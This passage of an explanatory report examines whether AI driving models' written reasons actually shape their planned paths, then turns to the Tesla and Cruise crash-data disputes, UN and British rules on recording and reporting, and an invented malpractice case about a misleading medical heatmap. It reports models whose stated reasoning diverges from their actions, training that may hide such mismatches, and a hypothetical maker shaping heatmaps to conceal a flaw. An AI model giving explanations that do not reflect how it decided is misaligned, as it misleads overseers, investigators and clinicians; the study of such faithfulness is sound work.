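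The Alpamayo models' text predicted their direction about as well as a coin toss would have. This comparison may underrate the models, because it uses only the end point of the path. A car that nudges right round a truck and then returns to its lane may end up on neither side, and one that nudges right on a left-hand bend will end up on the left. The published examples suggest that the models' text often describes small nudges like these.

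AutoVLA could have got its high score even if its explanations did not contribute to its manoeuvres, because it also receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left could produce both a text about turning left and a path to the left. This would explain why its text usually matches its path even though editing the text has little effect.

### Whether other tests agree

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) found an even wider mismatch. They published their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, in March and have since tested newer models on it. It contains a thousand unusual situations, such as road closures, accidents and bad weather, because lane-keeping requires little explanation. Software extracted the steering and acceleration actions from each model's text and compared them with the planned path. Across ten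 models, all the actions matched the path in only 3% to 50% of scenarios. The rate was 16% for Alpamayo-1.5 and 14% for its successor, Alpamayo 2, which planned the best paths.

AutoVLA's text and path matched fully in 29% of these scenarios, compared with 93% in the KAIST study. The two results are compatible because the KAIST study checked only whether text and path agreed on left versus right, while Wagner and colleagues also checked changes of speed and counted a scenario as fully coherent only if every action matched.

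They also removed the written reasoning from four driving models and scored the new paths from 0 to 10. The average scores changed by between −0.06 and +0.16. When they made the Alpamayo models' text so random that it became nonsense, the paths remained largely sensible. This fits KAIST's finding that Alpamayo-1.5's paths hardly depend on its text. For AutoVLA, KAIST measured how far the path moved, while the KITScenes score reflects how good the path was, and a path can move without getting better or worse.

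In one of the four models, OneVL, the text cannot influence the path. OneVL plans from internal numbers that it computes before writing anything, and a separate component turns those numbers into sentences. According to figures collected by Tang and colleagues, OneVL took 4.46 seconds on a planning test, while a version that reasoned in words took 6.58 seconds and scored slightly lower. Makers therefore have a good engineering reason to keep the text from influencing the path, and passengers would see the same kind of sentence either way.

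Wagner and colleagues then tested whether the text or the path was better when the two disagreed. They used a simple model of how a car moves to turn the stated actions into a path, and scored both versions. Excluding ties, the stated plan scored higher than the actual one 86% of the time for AutoVLA and 80% for OneVL, but only 46% for Alpamayo-1.5 and 38% for Alpamayo 2. The researchers conclude that written reasoning is more trustworthy for audits than people commonly assume. That may be true for an engineer who wants to know whether a model can work out a sensible plan. But anyone trying to establish what a car did would have a problem with AutoVLA, because when its text and path disagree, the text usually describes better driving than the car's own.

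*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models know what causes a car's behaviour. Suppose a car drives through a green light past a waiting pedestrian and a parked van. The light is a cause of the car's behaviour, the pedestrian would become one by stepping into the road, and the van is irrelevant. The researchers put 7,285 questions about such distinctions to 13 models. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 70.6%. The best driving model scored 69.3%, while random answers would have scored 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, though the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, which may have lowered its result.

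Models with better answers did not plan more accurate paths. The correlation between the two was about −0.1, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. This failing differs from the one KAIST measured, because a model could understand the scene well and still plan a path that doesn't follow its own text, or plan a path that closely follows text based on a misunderstanding of the scene.

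Chembu and colleagues also repeated the reason-swapping test, but on a single scene. A car was accelerating through a green light, and they replaced the model's reason with five incompatible ones, including an emergency stop and turns in both directions. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not noticeably change, even when they hid the camera images and the car's past motion so that nothing contradicted the false reason. They infer that the part of Alpamayo-1.5 that plans the path never uses the text. KAIST's results are better evidence because they cover 349 scenes, and they show that the text has some influence. Chembu and colleagues may have seen no change because KAIST's average shift of 0.64 metres is hard to see on a plot, or because it came mostly from other kinds of scene.

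### Training models to give matching reasons

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch through training in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026). Their driving model describes the scene, justifies a move, names the move (such as yielding) and then plans a path. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links in this sequence, including whether the description fits the image and whether the path fits the justification. In the final stage of its training, the driving model was rewarded both for passing Pinocchio's checks and for planning a path close to a human driver's.

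Pinocchio was trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 57.5% for a model trained to reason like an expert and 43.4% for one rewarded mainly for accurate paths. Pinocchio's paths were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 4.32 metres, compared with 4.17 for the model trained for accuracy. Google's Gemini judged the results and had also labelled the examples Pinocchio learned from, so part of the improvement may come from learning to match Gemini's judgements.

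Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. In five scenes (7.6%), their model responded to the hazard in both its stated reason and its path, and connected the two. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in three (4.6%). The 1.6-fold improvement they report is therefore a difference of two scenes.

They acknowledge that a model can pass every check and still compute its path without using the text. This kind of training could make an unfaithful explanation harder to recognise. Readers can tell that something is wrong when the reason contradicts the path, but the training removes such contradictions whether or not it makes the model use the reason to compute the path.

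The Alpamayo models allow a rough comparison, because Manalu and colleagues report that the released Alpamayo-1.5 had gone through reinforcement learning and the released Alpamayo-R1 had not. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently to changes of meaning, but was no more likely to move in the direction it stated. Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement between reasons and paths also lowers a model's score. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model they treat as its parent. OpenREAD, whose developers rewarded correct answers separately from the path, scored only 2.3 points below its own parent. Their hypothesis is based on three models that differ in many other ways.

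### What passengers prefer to hear

Passengers can often see whether a stated reason fits the road, but not whether it influenced the car's path. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three simulated rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the car gave vague explanations that would hide any mistake in recognising objects. It called every moving object except a pedestrian a "vehicle", and every traffic light a "traffic sign". On the other two rides, its explanations were specific, so passengers could hear mistakes such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The mistakes never affected the driving. Participants rated their feelings on a scale from 1 to 7.

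| Explanations during the ride | Anxiety | Feeling of safety | Urge to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.81 | 4.89 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 2.79 | 4.93 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious when half the explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides. Felt safety did not differ significantly between the ride with vague explanations and either ride with specific ones, although the paper's abstract suggests that vague explanations made people feel less safe. One participant said that general words made the car seem to understand its surroundings better.

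These results suggest that makers have an incentive to keep explanations vague, although Omeiza and colleagues don't draw this conclusion and instead urge makers to be transparent and improve their cars' perception. A maker whose car often misidentifies things could spend heavily on fixing it, or could have the car use vague terms such as "vehicle" and "road user". In this experiment, vague explanations left passengers about as calm as specific ones that were nearly always right. The evidence is limited because the study was small and never presented the same mistakes in both vague and specific terms. Some participants also complained that the vague explanations were hard to understand.

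Vague wording, such as calling a cyclist a "road user", would be hard to challenge as deception because it is true. A maker might also choose it to avoid overloading passengers. It would be manipulation if the maker chose it to hide known errors, and the person most likely to be harmed would be a backup driver or remote operator who needed to know that the car was making an error.

### What an investigator could get wrong

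The mismatches found so far are in research software, downloadable models and general-purpose models that developers can rent online. Manalu and colleagues used public releases of all four models they tested, and none of these studies tested software taken from a car on sale. Alpamayo is probably the closest to use on ordinary roads, because it is planned for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The version in a production car may differ from the download, and the tests don't show how the car would behave with its conventional backup system running.

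If a car like this crashed, its written reasons could lead an investigator to the wrong component. In one of the scenes that Foutter and colleagues altered, a cyclist appears in the road, and Alpamayo-1.5 generated text saying it would yield but planned a path that steered without slowing down. An investigator who trusted the text would conclude that the system had decided to give way and might look for a fault in the brakes, although the planned path would show that the model had never planned to brake.

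In the same test, the model trained with Pinocchio planned a suitable response to the hazard in 21 of the 66 scenes, but its text and path both addressed the hazard and matched each other in only five. Someone reading only the text might make the opposite mistake and decide that the cameras had missed a hazard to which the car was responding. Engineers would then work on the cameras and leave the real fault in place, and a court might blame the supplier of a part that had worked properly.

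A company could cause either mistake by handing over a complete and unaltered log of its car's reasons. Comparing the text with the planned path would expose a contradiction like the one about the cyclist, but not a reason that fits the path and did not influence it, as may often be the case with AutoVLA. To test for that, an investigator would have to change the reason or erase the object and run the model again. After a real crash, she would first have to get the model and the camera images from the company.

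## Two crash inquiries with incomplete company accounts, and the 2026 rule on recording driving data

After a Tesla killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida in 2019, lawyers for her estate and her injured boyfriend tried for about a year and a half to get the car's record of the crash from the company. Tesla told them it didn't have the record, although a copy had been on its servers since the day of the crash. In San Francisco in 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise had a video of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian, and its first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging. Both disputes were about what the car had detected and done, and whether the company had given outsiders a full account of it, rather than about a heatmap or a sentence written by a driving model.

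### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with little lighting. Autopilot combined cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver was supposed to watch the road throughout. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts, which the two sides largely accepted, in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

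On that road the cruise control kept the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about any of them or apply its emergency brakes. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured. McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking.

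About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert, but the car gave no reason for the abort. The two sides also disagreed about why the emergency brakes had not engaged, including whether pressing the accelerator had disabled them. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that no car on sale in 2019 would have braked automatically for a vehicle parked outside its lane, and that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs treated the lack of braking for such obstacles as one of the defects. A log showing that the car detected the Tahoe isn't enough to settle the dispute, because an investigator would also need to know how Tesla had designed the braking system to respond. Even Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' expert on crash reconstruction, acknowledged before the trial that he had never firmly concluded that the emergency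 brakes should have engaged.

### What the missing data could show

When a Tesla crashes, its computer normally packs the relevant data into a file called a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding before the crash. The plaintiffs wanted both because they claimed a defect in Autopilot had helped cause the crash.

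They also wanted the car's more detailed logs, which they said included two minutes of radar data and showed that the radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. At 62 mph, that is almost four seconds before impact. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts, cites Moore as saying that map data from the car's computer marked the area as a restricted zone for automatic steering, and that Autopilot stayed on anyway. This supported the plaintiffs' argument that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

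The data was therefore valuable, but people still had to interpret it, which can be hard, as the accounts of McGee's alerts show. According to one passage in the summary judgment order, he received no further alerts after one about 66 seconds before the crash, but another passage places the visual alert 1.65 seconds before it. Tesla later counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. Some of the difference may come from what each side counted as an alert, but a jury would need an expert to explain the discrepancy.

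### How the plaintiffs got the snapshot

The plaintiffs started asking for crash data in May 2023. Judge Bloom describes what followed in the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It normally indexes snapshots by the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer and by a trip number, and it said searches for both found nothing. It concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot, and in May 2024 it told the court it had no further log data.

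The Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Both sides inspected them on 30 October. Tesla extracted some additional logs but still produced no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the whole file from the Autopilot computer and made their own augmented video. They also found that the car had sent the file to Tesla after the crash, and Tesla admitted that it had held the data from the start.

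The plaintiffs obtained this evidence only because the police had kept the computers for more than five years. If the police had returned or discarded them, the plaintiffs would probably have had to accept Tesla's statement that the file did not exist.

### What the plaintiffs alleged and what the judge found

The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had deliberately hidden the snapshot. They claimed that somebody at the company had tried to delete it from the servers, and that Tesla had talked the Highway Patrol's investigator out of requesting it and later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They asked the judge either to rule for them without a trial or to treat it as settled that Autopilot was defective.

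Tesla replied that it had searched diligently and made a reasonable mistake, or at worst a careless one. It argued that it had no reason to try the unusual recovery methods the plaintiffs' experts used. It also argued that the delay had done no lasting harm because the plaintiffs had all the data well before the trial.

In April 2025 Judge Bloom mostly accepted Tesla's account of its intentions. She found that Tesla had negligently failed to find evidence in its possession, but was not persuaded that it had "willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence". She refused both of the plaintiffs' requests but ordered Tesla to pay their costs for obtaining and analysing the data.

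According to Electrek, the Highway Patrol investigator told the jury in July that a Tesla lawyer had said he needed only a letter, not a subpoena, and had told him what to write in it. The letter did not ask for the snapshot. The investigator also took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician said the data was corrupted. Moore testified that Tesla had received the snapshot within minutes of the crash. This testimony is more damaging to Tesla than the April order, but Electrek is openly critical of the company and presents deliberate concealment as a fact, which the judge had declined to do.

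Judge Michael A. Robinson sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 in a separate Florida lawsuit over a fatal crash, as an Electrek article makes clear. A later Electrek article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, mistakenly reports that the trial judge in this case sanctioned Tesla that month for "willful" violations here.

### What the jury decided

On 1 August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence had both caused the harm. It put 67% of the responsibility on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, a law firm's analysis, puts the compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's death and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had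 turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

The jury could award punitive damages only if it found clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It did not have to decide whether Tesla had hidden the snapshot. According to Tesla, Judge Bloom ruled late in the trial that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, because it happened after the crash and so could not have caused the injuries. She still let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed it knew its car was defective.

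Tesla claims that this evidence inflamed the jury, and it quotes the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings, who told a reporter she thought the punitive damages were due to a cover-up. She was guessing at the jurors' reasons, which the verdict doesn't include. The jury had other evidence that could support a large award. For example, Tesla had recorded 23 occasions in three months on which its system penalised McGee for not paying attention, but it had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. Still, Tesla's complaint is hard to dismiss, because the jury spent hours hearing about evidence that it was supposed to ignore when it set the largest part of the award.

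Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, as did a business coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

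Part of the appeal concerns how to calculate Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times the compensation. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the award. Tesla and the three states argue that the cap should be three times Tesla's own share, which is only about $128 million. Tesla also argues that Florida law allows no punitive damages here at all, citing a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to let the family of a driver killed in another Autopilot crash seek them.

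### What Cruise left out

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, ran driverless taxis. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

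The next day, Cruise told regulators and reporters about the first driver, the impact and the braking. Its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, did not mention that the car had moved again and dragged the woman, although people at Cruise already knew. The omission mattered because the dragging was the part of the crash that most clearly came from a fault in Cruise's software. The first driver had caused the initial collision, and Cruise could plausibly argue that its own car had little chance to avoid the impact.

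Cruise also had video calls with officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part of the video that ended with the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the full video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in January 2024 that Cruise employees had meant the video to show regulators what happened and had not pointed out the dragging, even though a poor internet connection interfered with the playback. It blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that employees had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise commissioned the report, which is a reason for some caution about that finding.

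Federal authorities took a harsher view. Under a consent order announced in September 2024, Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and agreed to closer supervision. In November it made a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, under which prosecutors do not pursue a criminal charge while the company meets certain conditions. Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine. California's utilities regulator had separately obtained $112,500. These sums were small for a company that had been spending well over a billion dollars a year. Losing its permits did much more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

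### Records of events and reasons for them

Tesla's missing snapshot and Cruise's omission involve different kinds of fault. A judge found Tesla negligent for failing to find its record but did not find that it had lied. Cruise had its record and admitted giving the government a false account. But outsiders had the same practical problem in both cases, because the company held the only convenient copy of the evidence and could describe it as it liked.

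Better explanation methods would not have solved this problem, because an investigator has to know which decision to ask about. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap of the Cruise car's camera images would not have helped an NHTSA official who didn't know that the car had moved after the impact.

In the Cruise case, the full record did help engineers explain the car's behavior. Exponent, an engineering firm working with Quinn Emanuel, found that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed how the software responded to collisions. The engineers reached their explanation by comparing the logs with the program's rules, not by computing an attribution. They could do this because an identifiable part of the software classified collisions and triggered the response, but a driving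 model may have no such part.

### The UN regulation adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted Regulation No. 185, the first international regulation for fully automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, it covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and light four-wheeled vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the UN expected the regulation to enter into force about a month later.

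The regulation relies heavily on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent human. The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and trials on real roads. Auditors also check the company's safety management, or how it identifies and handles risks from design to the end of the vehicle's life.

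A safety case is also a company's own account, so it can be incomplete in the same way as a crash report. To address this, the regulation requires manufacturers to keep monitoring how their systems perform once the vehicles are on the road and to report the results to the authorities. This helps find faults that testing missed, but Cruise was already required to report crashes when it left out the dragging. Manufacturers' reports are a much better safeguard if the authorities can compare them with the original data.

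That is the main purpose of the driving data recorder, which the new regulation also requires. According to UN News, the recorded data must be available for oversight. Delegates were still amending the recording specifications in the final version in June. An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 of 2020, shows in more detail what such a recorder can contain. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and hand control back to a driver when necessary. Its recorder must log:

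- each time the system is switched on or off, and which control the driver used to override it;
- each request for the driver to take over, with a coded cause such as a system failure or an absent driver;
- the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre;
- each collision that the car detects;
- each time the car begins to bring itself to a safe stop because the driver has not taken over;
- severe failures of the system or the vehicle.

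Each entry gives the date and the time to within a second, and identifies the software version. The recorder must survive a serious crash and resist tampering. When its memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. The rule leaves it to national law to determine who may read the data, so a regulator or the police may have access when a victim does not. Victims may then have to ask a court to order disclosure, which European law gives courts some power to do in civil claims.

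The coded causes explain why the system asked the driver to take over, but not why the car steered left or failed to brake for something it had detected. A driverless car needs a somewhat different list, since it may have no driver to take over. The UN's descriptions of the new regulation do not mention storing reasons for individual manoeuvres either. A manufacturer could choose to store the sentences that a driving model writes, though these may have had little influence on the car's path.

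A simple list of events would still have helped with the Cruise crash. An official who saw a collision followed seconds later by a new manoeuvre would have known to ask why the car had moved. The official would still have needed the video to learn that a woman was trapped under the car, because the software hadn't detected this and the list would not have shown it.

The regulation would not have helped the Benavides family even if it had existed in 2019, because it applies to systems that perform the whole driving task, and Autopilot left the driver in charge. Its effect in the United States is uncertain, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need UN approval to sell them there. A parallel set of global rules is meant for countries that allow self-certification, but each country still has to write those rules into its own law. The American delegate said at a meeting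 in January that her country planned to publish the draft rules for public comment, according to minutes included in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### British offences for false or withheld safety information

Britain has gone further in making individuals answer for what a company tells the authorities. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for a company in its approval scheme to give the government false or misleading information about the safety of a self-driving vehicle, or to withhold safety information it must provide. The company must name an individual responsible for the information, who can also be guilty, as can senior managers who agreed to the offence or knowingly allowed it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years for a more serious version of the offence, in which the false or missing information is connected to a later death or serious injury.

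A report like Cruise's would be an obvious candidate for the basic offence. The more serious offence would be harder to apply, because the woman was already injured when Cruise wrote its report. That offence fits better when a company hides a known fault to get a vehicle approved and the fault later kills someone. The Benavides case would probably fall outside the Act, because Autopilot was not a self-driving system and the court dispute was about what Tesla had failed to give the plaintiffs, not the government.

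The offences could also cover explanations. A company that sent the government altered explanations of its car's decisions, to make a fault look harmless, would be giving misleading safety information. But the Act provides a defence for those who took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A company could use this defence if it passed on, in good faith, a driving model's explanations that did not match the car's behaviour, at least until such mismatches became too well known to overlook.

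The Act became law in May 2024, but these offences did not take effect then. They depend on an approval scheme that the government aims to have running in the second half of 2027. Until companies enter that scheme, there will be few, if any, to prosecute.

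## A malpractice claim over a manipulated heatmap under American and European law

Britain's new offences punish people who mislead the government about a self-driving vehicle, but anyone who gets hurt still has to sue for compensation. In a lawsuit, a misleading explanation may be evidence that a doctor or a maker was at fault, and it also gives each of them a reason to blame the other. An invented medical case shows how such a lawsuit could proceed under American and European law.

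Ruth, an invented patient, has a chest CT scan that shows a small nodule in one lung. Competent radiologists who saw only the scan would disagree about whether to order another one in a few months. An AI classifier labels the nodule benign. Its heatmap is brightest over a fleck of calcium in the nodule, which radiologists often take as a sign that a nodule is harmless. Her radiologist agrees with the classifier and orders no further scan. Fourteen months later, doctors find that the nodule was cancerous and that the cancer has spread. Her chance of surviving five years has fallen from 40% to 15%.

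The classifier had relied mostly on a strip of text at the edge of the image. The text identified a scanner that the hospital uses for routine check-ups, where cancer is rare. An accurate heatmap would have highlighted the strip. Suppose that one of four things kept the radiologist from seeing this:

- An outsider broke into the hospital's network and altered the scan slightly before it reached the classifier, which moved the heatmap's colour to the calcium.
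- The maker knew about the strip and trained the model so that its heatmaps would always fall inside the nodule.
- The hospital installed an update to its image viewer that shifted every heatmap sideways, so the colour over the strip appeared over the nodule.
- Nobody interfered, but the heatmap method was unstable. A second scan a minute later would have produced the same label and a different heatmap.

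The label is wrong for the same reason in every version. The heatmap matters because it hid a clue that the label was unreliable.

### What an American patient has to prove

To win against the radiologist, Ruth has to prove that he fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done, and that this caused her injury. She will normally need another radiologist to testify about the standard. According to *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025), American doctors cannot remove this duty by contract, but many states cap the damages.

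The hospital generally has to pay for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example in how it chooses or maintains equipment. Many American radiologists work for separate practices, so the hospital may deny responsibility for the misreading.

Ruth can sue the maker, claiming that its product was defective. American law traditionally recognises defects in manufacturing, in design and in the information supplied with a product. Many courts test for a design defect by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger suggest in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest* that a feasible design with better explanations could support a design-defect claim. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, so Ruth would probably sue the maker for ordinary negligence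 as well.

Ruth could prove all this and still lose on causation. Her chance of surviving five years was 40% at the time of the first scan, so she can't show that she would probably have survived with prompt treatment. Many states avoid this result by compensating patients for a "loss of chance". Ruth's chance of survival fell by 25 percentage points, so a jury that valued the full harm at $1 million might award her $250,000. In other states she may get nothing for the lost chance.

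A claim based on the heatmap has another weakness, because Ruth has to show that an accurate heatmap would probably have led the radiologist to order another scan. The defendants can cite the *JAMA* trial, in which heatmaps that highlighted bones did not significantly help clinicians reject a false pneumonia score. Ruth can reply that those clinicians were not radiologists. Her radiologist's testimony might matter most, but he has an interest in saying that the heatmap deceived him.

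Ruth can avoid this problem by basing her claim on the classifier's reliance on the label instead. A classifier that judges nodules by a strip of text is badly designed, whatever its heatmaps look like. This is probably her best claim against the maker in all four versions. But her expert first has to discover that the classifier relies on the strip, and the misleading heatmap that reassured the radiologist makes that harder.

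### Whether the radiologist could reasonably rely on the heatmap

In *Explainable AI under contract and tort law*, Hacker, Krestel and colleagues (2020) draw mainly on German and American law to examine when a doctor who uses AI is negligent. They argue that a doctor who follows a wrong prediction from a model proven to outperform doctors is negligent only if the reasons to reject the prediction were obvious enough to a professional. A doctor who rejects the model's prediction on sound professional grounds is also protected, even if the prediction was right.

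On this view, Ruth's radiologist is probably safe from liability if the classifier had a strong record and the scan was ambiguous, but not if the scan alone clearly called for follow-up. The heatmap should not count for much in his defence, because it comes from the same model as the label and so does not independently confirm it.

Hacker and colleagues also think doctors could have a duty to use an AI model if it consistently outperforms doctors in independent studies and in real clinics, fits into the medical workflow, and is affordable for the practice. A practice that cannot afford it would have to refer the patient elsewhere. They generally count explainability as part of fitting into the workflow, so doctors would have no duty to use an unexplained model, except possibly one that is almost never wrong. If two models are equally accurate, doctors must choose the explainable one. If the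 explainable one is less accurate, they must weigh the lost accuracy against the errors its explanations would help them catch.

This argument assumes that explanations help doctors catch errors. The *JAMA* trial, which came after Hacker and colleagues wrote, gives little support to that assumption for heatmaps. Blackman and Veerapen reject the claim that doctors cannot exercise due diligence without an explanation, and compare AI tools with clinical practice guidelines. They object that many arguments for explainability assume that a doctor who uses an AI uses nothing else. Their position fits Ruth's case better, since the radiologist had the scan in front of him and could judge it without a heatmap. It also leaves him with less of an excuse if the scan looked suspicious.

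Wei and colleagues focus on what the law encourages doctors to do. They compare an "Oracle", which gives answers without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains itself as well as a doctor would. Suppose the Oracle is right with probability p. A doctor who wrongly rejects its advice bears the full liability, while one who follows wrong advice bears only a share s, with the rest falling on the maker. In simplified form, their model makes agreement the safer choice for the doctor whenever

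p > s / (1 + s).

If the doctor and the maker split the liability equally (s = 0.5), the doctor is better off agreeing with any Oracle that is right more than a third of the time. Such agreement protects the doctor but not the patient, so Wei and colleagues regard it as a form of defensive medicine.

With the AI Colleague, the doctor bears the full liability L for a wrong decision, because the explanation gave him the means to check. The expected costs are then

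- always agreeing: (1 − p)L
- checking every answer: (1 − d)(1 − p)L + wpL,

where d is the chance that he catches a wrong answer and w is the chance that he rejects a right one. Wei and colleagues assume that d = kpE and w = (1 − k)(1 − pE), where k is the doctor's diligence and E is the quality of the explanation, both on a scale up to 1. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, checking pays for any doctor whose diligence is above 0.5 if the explanations are perfect. If E is only 0.5, diligence has to be above 0.81.

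If a misleading heatmap hides every error, d falls to zero and checking costs (1 − p)L + wpL, which is never less than the cost of always agreeing. A conscientious doctor then gains nothing by checking the explanation. The assumption that better explanations raise d is also doubtful for heatmaps, for the reason Hacker and colleagues give.

Wei and colleagues accept that an explanation can fail to match the AI's actual reasoning, and they think the maker could be solely liable if a diligent doctor could not have noticed the mismatch. This seems fair, but it helps the doctor only if somebody can prove the mismatch. They also point out that once a product is accurate enough for certification, its maker benefits more from explainability than from further accuracy, because explanations shift responsibility to the doctor. That gives makers a reason to supply plausible explanations, whether or not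 they are faithful.

Jurors may not reason like legal scholars. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a cancer or a brain bleed. The jurors were more likely to side against him if an AI had found the abnormality than if he had worked without AI. If the AI had missed it too, they judged him about as harshly as if he had worked without it. The classifier's agreement with Ruth's radiologist therefore probably won't win him much sympathy. The experiment didn't test explanations, so a convincing heatmap might still make a difference.

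### The four versions in an American court

If an outsider altered the scan, the radiologist has a good defence, because such changes can be very hard to see. Ruth would have to show that the nodule needed follow-up anyway. She could argue that the hospital secured its network badly, and the hospital would argue that the intruder's crime was the real cause. American courts generally reject the hospital's argument when the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. Attacks on hospital networks are common, but one that only moves a heatmap is unusual, so the hospital could still deny that it should have foreseen this harm.

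The maker would also struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable, because federal law has required makers of many network-connected devices to plan for security flaws since 2023. But if the intruder got in through the hospital's image archive, the security flaw was probably not in the classifier. The intruder is plainly liable, but Ruth has little chance of recovering damages from him if nobody can identify him.

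If the maker shaped the explanation, Ruth's claim is strong in principle but may be the hardest to prove. An internal message about hiding the strip could support claims for defective design, failure to warn and fraud, as well as punitive damages. American lawyers can demand a lot of evidence before trial, but the Benavides case shows how slow this can be. Ruth also has nothing like the car computer the police kept. Without proof of intent, she could still claim defective design, but the claims for fraud and punitive damages would probably fail, because the maker could say its training method was an honest attempt to make heatmaps easier to read.

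If Ruth cannot prove the defect either, the radiologist may end up paying for what the maker did. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, treat this as a liability gap too. They use the term for any mismatch between legal liability and moral responsibility, including cases in which the law holds the wrong person liable because he was closest to the harm. Wei and colleagues likewise warn that if a defect in the AI is too hard to prove, a patient may sue the doctor because it is simpler.

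The faulty viewer update gives Ruth her best claim against the hospital. It shifted every heatmap, so a basic test would probably have revealed the problem, and other patients' images can show when it began. The radiologist is also more exposed to liability in this version, because he had reason to distrust Ruth's heatmap if he had seen colour outside the body on other scans. The maker can argue that the hospital changed the product after sale, unless the maker wrote the update or told hospitals that it was compatible.

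Each defendant could try to avoid liability by blaming the others. Custers and colleagues suggest that the law could presume everyone involved is liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. Ruth would then not have to work out whose software moved the colour. But the presumption could burden companies that had little control over the result, and Custers and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may discourage innovation.

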